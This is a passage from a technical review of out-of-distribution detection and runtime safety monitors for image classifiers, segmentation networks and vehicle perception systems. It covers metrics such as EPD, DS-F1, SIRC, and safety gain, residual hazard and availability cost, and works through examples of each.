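*CURE-OOD* (2026) groups CT scans by scanner parameters and reports that shifts in these parameters notably reduce the performance of models that predict cancer patients' survival. Mainstream detectors designed for classifiers can fail on this task, so they may not flag the shifted scans.

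Confidence can also fail to signal an error. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes testing a radiology model on an artificial chest X-ray with an apple in it. The model got it wrong, and the report warns that a model can be confidently wrong when an unfamiliar object resembles a familiar one, as an apple resembles a prosthesis. The company's own system rejects inputs it identifies as out-of-distribution. An anomaly flag would be a good error warning for the X-ray with the apple, but it would often be a false alarm for an image with a ruler in it.

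### Expected Performance Drop

One way to handle this difference is to weight each missed anomaly by the harm it does. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for segmentation, in which a network marks the region of a scan that a tumour occupies. A segmentation can be partly right, so it is scored with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if the marked region matches the true one and 0 if the two don't overlap.

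They set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary scans. If $S_0$ is the average Dice score on ordinary scans and $S(x)$ the score on an anomalous scan $x$, then

$$\text{EPD} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{anomalous}}\big[(S_0 - S(x)) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ accepted}]\big]$$

A lower Expected Performance Drop (EPD) is better. Each accepted scan adds the quality lost on it, and rejected scans add nothing.

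Suppose $S_0$ is 0.80 and two anomalous scans arrive. One comes from a new scanner and looks different, but the network still scores 0.79 on it. The other is blurred because the patient moved, and the network scores only 0.30 on it.

| Detector rejects | Loss on the harmless scan | Loss on the harmful scan | EPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither scan | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| Only the harmless scan | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
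| Only the harmful scan | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Both scans | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third detectors each catch one anomaly out of two, so they would score the same on an ordinary OOD test. Under EPD, the second is almost as bad as no detector, and the third is almost perfect.

Vasiliuk and colleagues used EPD to re-score a benchmark from their earlier paper, *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). In that paper, even the best method failed to flag 31% of the anomalous scans on average. The benchmark has one network that looks for lung nodules in CT scans and another that looks for a tumour of the hearing nerve in MRI scans. Each is tested under several shifts, including a change of scanner.

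Without a detector, changing scanners lowered the Dice score by 0.32 on the CT scans but by only 0.03 on the MRI scans. A simple detector based on the histogram of image intensities identified scans from the new MRI scanner perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, even though the change had barely affected the Dice score. On the CT scans, its AUROC was 73%, and it reduced the drop only from 0.32 to 0.27.

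On the new CT scanner, the detector with the best EPD (0.23) had an AUROC of 51%, so it was no better than guessing at telling the new scanner's images from the old ones. But it evidently rejected more of the scans on which segmentation failed. Similarly, on the MRI shifts, the detector based on the entropy of the network's predictions had the best average EPD but the worst average AUROC, at 47%. It tended to accept scans from new groups of patients, many of which the network segmented well.

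A method with a good AUROC could also make the system worse. Generalized ODIN averaged an AUROC of 89% on the MRI shifts, but its EPD was 0.06, compared with 0.05 with no detector. EPD reflects this because it also counts any harm a method does to the segmentation network itself.

However, EPD hardly penalises a detector for rejecting usable scans. In the invented example, rejecting both scans gives the best score, although one of them was usable. The rule that the detector must accept 95% of ordinary scans doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover unusual ones. On the real MRI data, the histogram detector gets a perfect EPD of 0 by rejecting essentially every scan from the new scanner, which avoids an average loss of 0.03. A hospital that had just bought that scanner would probably rather keep the scans, so it would need to know the share of usable scans rejected as well as the EPD.

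### Toxicologic pathology, where the abnormality is the target

A flag can also be useful in itself, whatever the classifier predicts. Before a drug reaches human trials, pathologists examine tissue from treated animals for signs of poisoning. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for slides of mouse liver. The system labels every pixel as healthy, as one of several known abnormalities such as necrosis or inflammation, or as an unknown anomaly.

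To label a pixel, the system first predicts a known class. It then rescales the pixel's features to length one, as Müller and Hein recommend, and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that class. If the distance is too large for that class, the system labels the pixel an unknown anomaly. Graf and colleagues tested this label on two categories they had left out of training: single dying cells, and faults in staining or processing.

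In this evaluation, a result counts as a success if abnormal tissue gets any label except "healthy". Calling necrosis "inflammation" or "unknown" is acceptable because the pathologist will still look at the abnormal tissue. The table compares three versions of the system on the test set. The first column averages over the kinds of abnormality, so that common ones don't hide poor results on rare ones.

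| Score and threshold | Abnormal tissue labelled healthy | Healthy tissue labelled abnormal | Known abnormalities given a wrong label | Left-out categories labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, one threshold per class | 3.32% | 0.33% | 5.04% | 30.05% |
| Mahalanobis, one threshold for all | 0.20% | 0.32% | 29.70% | 0.30% |
| Mahalanobis, one threshold per class | 0.16% | 0.35% | 6.07% | 0.11% |

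MSP is the most accurate of the three on the known abnormalities, but it would be a bad choice for this job because it labels 30% of the tissue in the left-out categories as healthy. The Mahalanobis version with a single threshold mislabels nearly 30% of the known abnormal tissue, usually as "unknown", but misses almost none of it. Using a separate threshold for each class mostly fixes the labels and hardly changes the number of misses. Classifier accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of whether this system overlooks damage, though it still matters to a pathologist who wants to know what kind of damage the drug causes.

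Here too, unusual tissue is not always abnormal. In slides from a separate drug study, the system flagged some healthy liver cells as unknown because they had used up their glycogen, a stored sugar, and so looked denser and pinker than most of the training tissue. Graf and colleagues say this is not an error, since the cells do differ from the training data. That is a fair description of an anomaly detector, but under their own success rule, healthy tissue labeled abnormal is a false alarm, and the flag would not help a pathologist looking for poisoning.

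Such false alarms matter more when damage is rare. If 1% of a slide is abnormal and the rates in the bottom row of the table apply, about 74% of the flagged tissue is abnormal. If only 0.1% of the slide is abnormal, the figure falls to about 22%. On six slides from untreated animals, most false alarms were at the edges of the tissue or covered only a fraction of a cell nucleus, so simple filters could probably remove many of them. The very low miss rate may not hold in other settings, because it comes from one organ in one species and only two left-out categories.

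## Two scores instead of one: separating unfamiliar inputs from doubtful predictions

A system can refuse a prediction for two reasons, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as refusing where the label itself is ambiguous, and novelty rejection as refusing where there was little or no training data. A single score does not show which reason applies. A system can instead use separate anomaly and confidence scores, each with its own threshold, which sorts every input into one of four groups.

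| | Confident prediction | Doubtful prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A dog on a lawn at noon, labelled "dog" | A small fluffy dog that could be a cat |
| Unfamiliar input | A dog under a street lamp, labelled "dog", or a sheep, also labelled "dog" | A dog in near darkness, or a sheep that the classifier splits between "dog" and "cat" |

The system should accept confident predictions on familiar inputs, though some will still be wrong. If an input is familiar but its prediction is doubtful, the system should send it to a person who can choose between the known classes. If the input is unfamiliar and its prediction is doubtful, there are two reasons to reject it.

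Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) describe an early system of this kind in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU). DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the training features and treats low density as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. It measures doubt about the prediction by the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly. It also limits how far each layer can stretch its input, to help prevent new objects from getting the same features as known ones.

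Separate scores help when a team is choosing which images to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and a pool of about 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing new images by feature density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Choosing them by softmax entropy never gave much more than 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits, and labelling more of those does not make them less ambiguous.

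### Unfamiliar but confident

The bottom left group is the hardest to handle because it contains both correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs and confident errors on unknown classes. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against trusting any prediction on a low-density input. That advice is right for the sheep but too strict for the dog. It would also have rejected the predictions for most of the moderately brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, which the classifier got right.

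Neither score can divide this group, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. One candidate is disagreement between separately trained networks. Mukhoti and colleagues show that softmax entropy on an unfamiliar input can be low, high or anything in between, depending on which network happens to be used. An ensemble exposes this, because its total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{entropy of the average}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\overline{H[p]}}_{\text{average entropy}}$$

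Suppose one network gives "dog" 99% and another gives "cat" 99%. The averaged prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.06, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.64. If both networks give "dog" 99%, the disagreement is zero. Two networks that have learned what a dog looks like should agree on the dog under the street lamp, but they may disagree on a sheep because neither label is correct.

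That argument is reasonable, but the DDU experiments didn't test it on this exact split. Agreement can also be misleading, because networks trained on the same pictures can make the same mistake. Disagreement among five networks separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 97%, but disagreement among three networks reached only 55–58% for ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of new objects picked to fool a classifier.

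A team can also compare the image with examples of the predicted class, as Dong and colleagues do with their prototypes. Labeling a sample of images gives the most dependable evidence. If the team labels 50 randomly chosen images from this group and 45 predictions are right, the group is mostly covariate shift, with an estimated accuracy of 90%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. This estimate applies to the whole group and doesn't identify which of the unlabeled images are misclassified.

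In a close parallel from robotics, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sorts robot runs by whether they succeeded and whether the situation was familiar, and argues that a useful monitor must tell an unfamiliar success from a familiar failure. Its scores were higher on average for failed runs than for successful ones, but the difference was generally smaller for scores based on the robot's actions than for scores based on its inputs. In image classifiers, by contrast, scores based on the output have mostly been the best at revealing errors.

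### Counting accepts and rejects

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues turn the two-score idea into a way of evaluating classifiers. Both of their scores are high for good inputs, so the system accepts a prediction when

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

where $s_{\text{OOD}}$ measures familiarity and $s_{\text{ID}}$ measures confidence in the label. A true accept is an accepted, correctly classified image of a known class. A false accept is any other accepted image, whether a misclassified known object or a new one. Every known-class image that isn't a true accept counts as a false reject.

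Take an invented test set with 100 images of known classes, of which the classifier gets 80 right, and 50 images of new classes.

| | Known, right | Known, wrong | New class | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test set | 80 | 20 | 50 | – |
| Accepted with a confidence threshold only | 72 | 8 | 20 | 72.0% |
| Accepted with both thresholds | 68 | 8 | 8 | 73.9% |

Using both thresholds gives 68 true accepts, 16 false accepts and 32 false rejects. Precision is 68/84, recall is 68/100, and F1 is their harmonic mean. DS-F1 (double-scoring F1) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds gives on the test set.

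The 32 images counted as false rejects include 12 misclassified images that the system was right to reject and eight more that it accepted. Recall therefore can't exceed the classifier's accuracy $a$, and even perfect rejection gives an F1 of only $2a/(1+a)$. For the paper's CIFAR-100 classifier, which is 77.3% accurate, the highest possible F1 is about 87%.

DS-AURC extends AURC, the average error rate among accepted predictions, to pairs of thresholds. Coverage here is the share of known-class images accepted, and an accepted new object counts as an error. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage but different error rates, or risks. The pair in the table accepts 76 known images, 8 of them misclassified, and 8 new objects, for a risk of 16/84, or 19%. Another pair might also accept 76 known images, with only 6 misclassified, but accept 15 new objects, for a risk of 21/91, or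 23%. DS-AURC uses the lowest risk at each coverage, which is 19% in this comparison, and averages these risks over all coverages.

### Large gains on distant outliers, small ones on near outliers

Li and colleagues used MSP as the confidence score and tried about a dozen familiarity scores alongside it. The classifiers were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B, a vision transformer, for ImageNet. The far outliers include textures and, for CIFAR-100, handwritten digits, while the near outliers resemble the known classes. For the second score, the table uses the ordinary anomaly score that gave the lowest DS-AURC. AURC values are in thousandths.

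| Known classes and outliers | Second score | AURC, MSP alone | DS-AURC, both | F1, MSP alone | DS-F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | Nearest neighbours | 202.59 | 197.30 | 67.42% | 67.67% |
| CIFAR-100, far | GRAM | 368.07 | 313.08 | 57.03% | 59.16% |
| ImageNet, near | Mahalanobis | 241.44 | 226.20 | 70.55% | 70.56% |
| ImageNet, far | Mahalanobis | 98.15 | 77.30 | 79.05% | 79.26% |

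Adding a second score cut AURC by 15% and 21% for far outliers, but by only 3% and 6% for near ones. Near and far rows can't be compared directly, because both measures depend on how many outliers are in the mix. GRAM alone had the worst AURC of all the scores on the far CIFAR-100 mix, 548.61, but it was the best score to combine with MSP. Krumpl and colleagues had found that GRAM can't rank a classifier's errors at all, but MSP ranks them when the two scores are combined.

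F1 hardly changed on ImageNet, even where AURC fell by a fifth. The second threshold must therefore add very little at the coverage where MSP alone gives its best F1, and most of the benefit lies at other operating points. A team that plans to run the system near that coverage would gain almost nothing from adding the Mahalanobis distance.

### How much of the gain survives

Double scoring can't do worse than a single score under these metrics, because setting the second threshold low enough to accept everything reproduces the single-score system. Li and colleagues prove that DS-F1 is therefore always at least as high as F1, so only the size of the gain is informative. The metrics also use thresholds chosen to give the best results, using the correct answers, and the researchers tuned the settings of the anomaly scores on validation images that included outliers.

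One of Li and colleagues' tables is inconsistent with the definition. The acceptance rule treats the two scores identically, so swapping their roles should change nothing. Yet on near outliers for CIFAR-100, using ViM for familiarity and MSP for confidence gave a DS-AURC of 198.39, while the reverse gave 673.00. The reversed pair also had a DS-F1 of 47.25%, well below that of MSP alone, a result the proof rules out. The two calculations must have differed in some way, perhaps in the grid of thresholds. Li and colleagues conclude from this table that ViM is a poor confidence score. Other studies make that plausible, but these figures are weak support for it.

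In a fairer test, Li and colleagues set the thresholds in advance, tuning them on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 outliers. They then applied the thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used ReAct for the familiarity score.

| Rule | F1 on MNIST mix, thresholds tuned on CIFAR-10 | F1 on MNIST mix, ideal thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
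| ReAct only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Two thresholds still beat one by 1.1 percentage points. But the pair did 5.9 points worse when tuned on the wrong outliers, and a single well-chosen ReAct threshold would easily have beaten that badly chosen pair. The ideal confidence threshold fell from 0.927 to 0.371 between the two mixes. This is only one experiment, but the result agrees with what Dang and colleagues found about unforeseen threats. Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds is underexplored, and suggest using generative models to make synthetic calibration images.

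The test sets also leave out known objects in unusual conditions. They contain only ordinary images and new classes, so rejecting an unfamiliar image never discards a correct prediction. Suppose the invented test set also had 50 images of known objects in odd light, 40 of them classified correctly. The confidence threshold accepts 35 of the correctly classified images and 5 of the misclassified ones. The anomaly threshold, which rejected 12 of the 20 new objects with confident predictions, also rejects 60% of these 40 accepted images.

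| | Right predictions accepted | Errors and new objects accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 107 | 33 | 73.8% |
| Both thresholds | 82 | 18 | 65.6% |

The second threshold, which raised F1 by two points before, now lowers it by eight. Choosing thresholds by DS-F1 would loosen the anomaly threshold, but only if the test set included such images. The published gains therefore apply to streams in which unfamiliar inputs show new kinds of objects. They could become losses for a camera that mostly records familiar objects in bad weather.

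### The SURE+ training recipe

Li and colleagues also propose SURE+, a method for training the classifier that simplifies an earlier one called SURE. Its loss is the sum of three terms: the ordinary classification loss, a loss on blends of two training images (RegMixup), and a loss on images mixed with texture pictures (RegPixMix). In RegMixup, the blended image is $\kappa x + (1-\kappa)x'$, and the network is trained to divide its probability between the two images' labels in the same proportion.

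The optimiser is a milder version of the sharpness-aware method that Zhu and colleagues used to find flat minima. The recipe keeps a running average of the weights during training, then recomputes the network's normalisation statistics in a final pass over the training images. SURE+ drops two parts of SURE, a loss that ranks predictions by correctness and a cosine-based classifier, because they added complexity for marginal gains.

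| Training on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | DS-AURC near / far, MSP only | DS-AURC near / far, MSP and nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 202.4 / 367.6 | 197.3 / 334.7 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 199.1 / 393.3 | 182.9 / 339.7 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 173.5 / 314.0 | 173.5 / 252.9 |

On CIFAR-100 the improvement is large and appears in both tasks separately. AURC on ordinary images fell from 61.6 to 39.4, and MSP's AUROC for far outliers rose from 79.3% to 83.0%. Better training with MSP alone (314.0) beat ordinary training with two scores (334.7). Some of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, which improves the best achievable result on every measure here.

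The paper's results do not clearly support its claim that every component contributes. With MSP, switching to the running average worsened the far result from 352.5 to 420.1, and recomputing the statistics brought it back to 355.6. The new optimiser then raised it to 368.0, and only RegPixMix brought it below its starting value, to 314.0.

SURE+ also wasn't the best on every measure on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large DINOv3 transformer. SURE+ had the highest accuracy, at 88.5%, and the best results on far outliers. But its lowest DS-AURC on near outliers was 144.7, and training with PixMix, the technique behind RegPixMix, achieved a better score of 139.8 when paired with the Mahalanobis distance.

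### Combining two scores into one number

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a system that rejects both errors and new objects has no need to tell them apart. Their method, SIRC, merges a confidence score $S_1$ and a familiarity score $S_2$ into

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\,\big(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\big)$$

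and rejects an input when $C$ is low. With MSP as $S_1$, the first bracket is simply the doubt, $1 - \text{MSP}$. The second bracket multiplies it. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of ordinary images and $b$ to one over the standard deviation, so the multiplier is 1.05 for an average image, 2 at three deviations below average and 8.4 at five.

An ordinary image with an MSP of 0.80 gets a penalty of 0.21. An image with an MSP of 0.95 that lies five deviations out gets 0.42, so the system rejects it first. But an equally unfamiliar image with an MSP of 0.999 gets only 0.008. SIRC accepts very confident predictions unless the image is extremely unfamiliar, so it tends to accept both the dog under the street lamp and the confidently mislabelled sheep. Xia and Bouganis did not design SIRC for images like the dog; they define OOD images as having no valid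 label and describe covariate shift as a different problem.

They tested SIRC on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Both columns below give the AUROC against correct predictions.

| Score | Misclassified images | New classes, average |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| Residual alone | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| SIRC, from MSP and the residual | Within 0.2 points of MSP | 92.6% |

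SIRC improved detection of new classes with almost no loss in finding errors, which energy and ViM did not manage. A bad second score does little harm. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual was worse than guessing, at 38.1%, but SIRC still reached 95.5%, against 95.8% for MSP. When ordinary errors made up most of the total penalty, plain MSP remained the best choice. SIRC's advantage also did not carry over to DeiT-B. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same combination had an AURC of 102.87 on the far ImageNet mix, slightly worse than MSP's 98.15.

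Narasimhan and colleagues add the two quantities where SIRC multiplies them. Their combination of Chow's rule with the density ratio rejects $x$ when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\big(1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in})} > c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of accepting an outlier. With both at 0.1, a doubt above 0.125 or a density ratio above 1 is enough by itself for the rule to reject an input. The rule also rejects an input with a doubt of 0.08 and a ratio of 0.6, since $0.064 + 0.06$ exceeds 0.1. Two separate thresholds at 0.125 and 1 would accept that input. Lowering them enough to reject it would also reject inputs that the optimal rule accepts, such as one with a doubt of 0.1 and a ratio of zero.

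So two separate thresholds aren't optimal, even with perfect scores. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove a similar result for a system that must accept a fixed share of familiar inputs. The best boundary is a straight line when doubt is plotted against the density ratio, and neither SIRC nor any ordinary anomaly score reproduces it. This undercuts Li and colleagues' argument that a single number can hardly be enough, since one number is enough if it combines doubt and the density ratio correctly.

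The density ratio is usually unknown, so the plug-in rule of Narasimhan and colleagues substitutes an existing anomaly score for it, and the results vary widely. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, using the residual as the second score lowered their combined risk measure (lower is better) from 0.318 with plain MSP to 0.204 when the outliers were house numbers, but raised it from 0.350 to 0.461 when they were textures. On ImageNet, the residual version beat every competing method on five of eight outlier sets, while a version based on the size of the feature vector did worse than plain MSP on all eight.

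Franc and colleagues instead estimate the ratio from unlabelled images that mix familiar inputs with outliers, like those a deployed camera might collect. With a ResNet-50 and new objects resembling ImageNet classes, the area under their combined risk curve was 17.5% for MSP and 14.3% for the estimated ratio alone. A linear combination of the two lowered it to 6.4%, compared with 14.3% for SIRC using the same two scores. When ready-made anomaly scores replaced the ratio, however, the best linear combination reached only 17.4% and the best SIRC version 17.0%.

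Those good results depend on the outliers in the unlabelled mix resembling those in the test, and here both came from the same collection. Franc and colleagues also prove that no method that learns from ordinary data alone can guarantee a near-optimal rule for every possible kind of outlier. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained with one kind of outlier and tested with another, their versions that used no outliers often did better.

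Unlike some current software, *probly* (2026), a library for uncertainty estimation, keeps DDU's density and entropy scores separate and by default does not combine them into a total. When a user asks it to reject predictions, it uses only the entropy, so it accepts a confident prediction no matter how unfamiliar the image is.

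## Monitors in vehicles and aircraft: reading a flag in operation

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) presents a system for finding a safe place to land a drone that has lost its position over a city. The drone photographs the ground from about 50 metres up, and a neural network labels every pixel as road, building, tree and so on. Software then lists circular landing zones that contain no roads, cars or buildings, and ranks them by hazard.

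A monitor checks the best landing zone before the drone commits to it. The network first processes a shrunken image to save time, so the monitor runs the network again on a full-resolution patch around the zone and rejects the zone if anything forbidden appears. The drone then tries the next zone, and if the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

This monitor checks directly for errors, not anomalies, but it shows the harm a wrong rejection can do. Guerin and colleagues tested it on 70 labelled images, with and without simulated faults. They gave each landing spot a hazard score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the spot contains something forbidden. The last column shows how much the monitor lowered the average hazard score of the spot finally chosen.

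| Fault and monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Hazard removed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, full-resolution check | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Shifted pixels, full-resolution check | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels, two further checks added | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 |
| Motion blur, full-resolution check | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |

The two further checks reject zones where the network is uncertain about a pixel's label. With shifted pixels, they caught more of the unsafe zones but removed less than half as much hazard. They also rejected nearly twice as many safe zones, so the drone may have to land in a worse zone or use its parachute. Under motion blur, the monitor caught 94% of the unsafe zones but hardly made the landing safer.

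### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turned this way of judging a monitor into three general measures. They give every prediction a safety return $R^S$, which is low if it leads to harm, and a mission return $R^M$, which is high if the system gets on with its job. Let $f$ be the model, $m$ the monitor and $f^*$ a model that is always right. Averaged over a labelled test set, the measures are

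$$\text{SG} = \overline{R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f}, \qquad \text{RH} = \overline{R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}}, \qquad \text{AC} = \overline{R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}}$$

Safety gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful work lost.

For a classifier whose errors all matter equally, the three measures are simply shares of all images. SG is the share that is misclassified and flagged, RH the share that is misclassified and accepted, and AC the share that is correctly classified and flagged. Error precision and error recall follow directly:

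$$\text{error precision} = \frac{\text{SG}}{\text{SG} + \text{AC}}, \qquad \text{error recall} = \frac{\text{SG}}{\text{SG} + \text{RH}}$$

Guerin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 photographs, some with altered brightness. One monitor flagged images that produced unusual features in the classifier itself. It had an SG of 0.074, an RH of 0.251 and an AC of 0.154. These figures mean that the classifier misclassified about 32% of the flagged images. This was also its error rate over all images, so a flagged image was no more likely to be misclassified than an average image. A second monitor used features from a separate network trained to compress and rebuild images. The classifier misclassified 38% of the images this monitor flagged, so it was only slightly better at finding errors.

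The measures become more useful when the returns describe what happens to the whole system. In a driving simulator, Guerin and colleagues had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars in front of a car with automatic braking. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults and scored the monitor in two ways.

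| What counts as harm | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection error in a single frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Scored frame by frame, the car's monitor caught 76% of the errors and wrongly flagged only 6.5% of all frames. But it prevented only half of the collisions and cut the car's driving time by 80%. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so an early false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed. The drone's monitor also did worse at system level. It removed about 80% of the hazard when candidate zones were scored separately, but only about a third when the score covered just the landing spot finally chosen.

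The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends evaluating a monitor within its system, for instance by replaying the same scenarios with and without it. For a car that brakes at every flag, the number of false alarms per journey probably matters more than AUROC.

### Monitors for missed objects on the road

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a network that finds road users in laser scans of the street. The network missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car in 15% of the 6,019 test frames, which are called "error frames". TRIM summarises the network's internal activity over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. A small second network, trained on labelled errors, then uses this summary to estimate the chance of a miss.

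The first two columns below come from the paper, and the error precision follows from them.

| Error frames flagged | Error-free frames flagged | Error precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

Catching four in five error frames thus means flagging half of the frames in which nothing was missed. TRIM's AUROC for errors was 70.4%, compared with 61.7% for an anomaly score that measures distance to the nearest error-free training frames. The network's top confidence scored 43.6%, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that are easy to detect. Confidence is a good error score for classifiers, but when a detector misses a pedestrian, it may produce no detection and therefore no low confidence score.

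*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports even worse results for anomaly scores. It tests how well various scores identify ordinary photographs in which a detector missed a person. The AUROC was 52.5% for GRAM, 53.3% for ViM and 54.3% for nearest neighbours, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's own monitor reached 92.9%. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and is trained on labelled examples to recognise which mismatches go with missed people.

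Those labels give it a large advantage, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. A simpler monitor trained on the same labels, but using only DINO's features, did much worse, so comparing the two models also helps the monitor. At a threshold meant to reject 5% of the images without missed people, the share of people detected in accepted photographs rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. On drawings, tattoos, bad-weather photographs and other shifted images, it rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion that recall is about 85% on both ordinary and novel images is therefore wrong for the novel ones. The nearest-neighbour method improved to an AUROC of 68.9% on the shifted images, since unusual images coincide with failures more often when the shift is extreme.

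A monitor with a low availability cost may also catch few errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained monitors to predict missed objects from readable conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. Their preferred monitor had an AC of only 0.014, but its SG was 0.018, which means it caught about 4% of the errors. For the most dangerous error they studied, missing a stopped car ahead, its SG was zero. A neural network given the same conditions caught about 85% of these errors but rejected 77% of all images.

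Salvi and colleagues present their monitor as protecting the car with little downside, but the zero does not support this. The comparison is also rough, because SG and RH should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same images, but in their results the total for all missed objects varies from 0.40 to 0.47.

### A day of 100,000 images

The following invented example shows how useful a typical anomaly detector's flags would be in a working camera system. The camera takes 100,000 images a day, and 2% of them show known objects in shifted conditions. The classifier is 98% accurate on ordinary images and 85% accurate on shifted ones. The detector flags 5% of ordinary images and 90% of shifted ones. Within each group, it flags correct and incorrect predictions at the same rate.

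| | Images | Errors | Flags | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 1,960 | 4,900 | 98 |
| Shifted | 2,000 | 300 | 1,800 | 270 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,260 | 6,700 | 368 |

Of the 6,700 flagged predictions, 368 are wrong, so error precision is 5.5%. The error rate among unflagged images is 2.0%. A flagged prediction is therefore nearly three times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but 94.5% of flagged predictions are still correct. Only 16% of all errors are flagged (the error recall), because most errors are on ordinary images.

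Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Flags | Error precision | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,700 | 5.5% | 16% |
| Detector flags 1% of ordinary images | 2,780 | 10.4% | 13% |
| Detector flags exactly the shifted images | 2,000 | 15.0% | 13% |
| Detector flags a quarter of the errors on ordinary images, with the same total | 6,700 | 11.3% | 34% |
| Classifier is 50% accurate on shifted images | 6,700 | 14.9% | 34% |
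| 20% of images are shifted | 22,000 | 12.6% | 60% |
| The 2% show new classes, so every label is wrong | 6,700 | 28.3% | 48% |

Better anomaly detection raises error precision only to 15%, the classifier's error rate on shifted images. The same limit applied to the perfect detector on brightened CIFAR-10 photographs. Better detection also slightly lowers recall, because the detector no longer flags a few ordinary errors by accident. Precision rises most when new classes replace the shifted images, so an engineer should first find out what kinds of unusual images arrive.

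### Flags as notices of missing evidence

Flagging a prediction can be useful even if the prediction is correct, because the flag can show that the input came from conditions the test didn't cover. Engineers measured the classifier's 98% accuracy on labelled images, and that figure applies only to images like those. Nobody knows how accurate the classifier is in other conditions.

A single correct answer in fog is weak evidence that the classifier is reliable there. If an engineer thinks the classifier is equally likely to be 98% or 85% accurate in fog, one correctly labeled foggy image raises the probability that it is 98% accurate only from 50% to 54%, since $0.98 / (0.98 + 0.85) = 0.54$. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate in fog is below 2%, the engineer would need about 150 randomly chosen foggy images, all classified correctly.

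The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence, including performance monitoring, that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which an AI component is designed to work, including environment, location and time of day. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be monitored in operation and checked against the training distribution. An operator might restrict a system to certain altitudes, daylight hours or weather.

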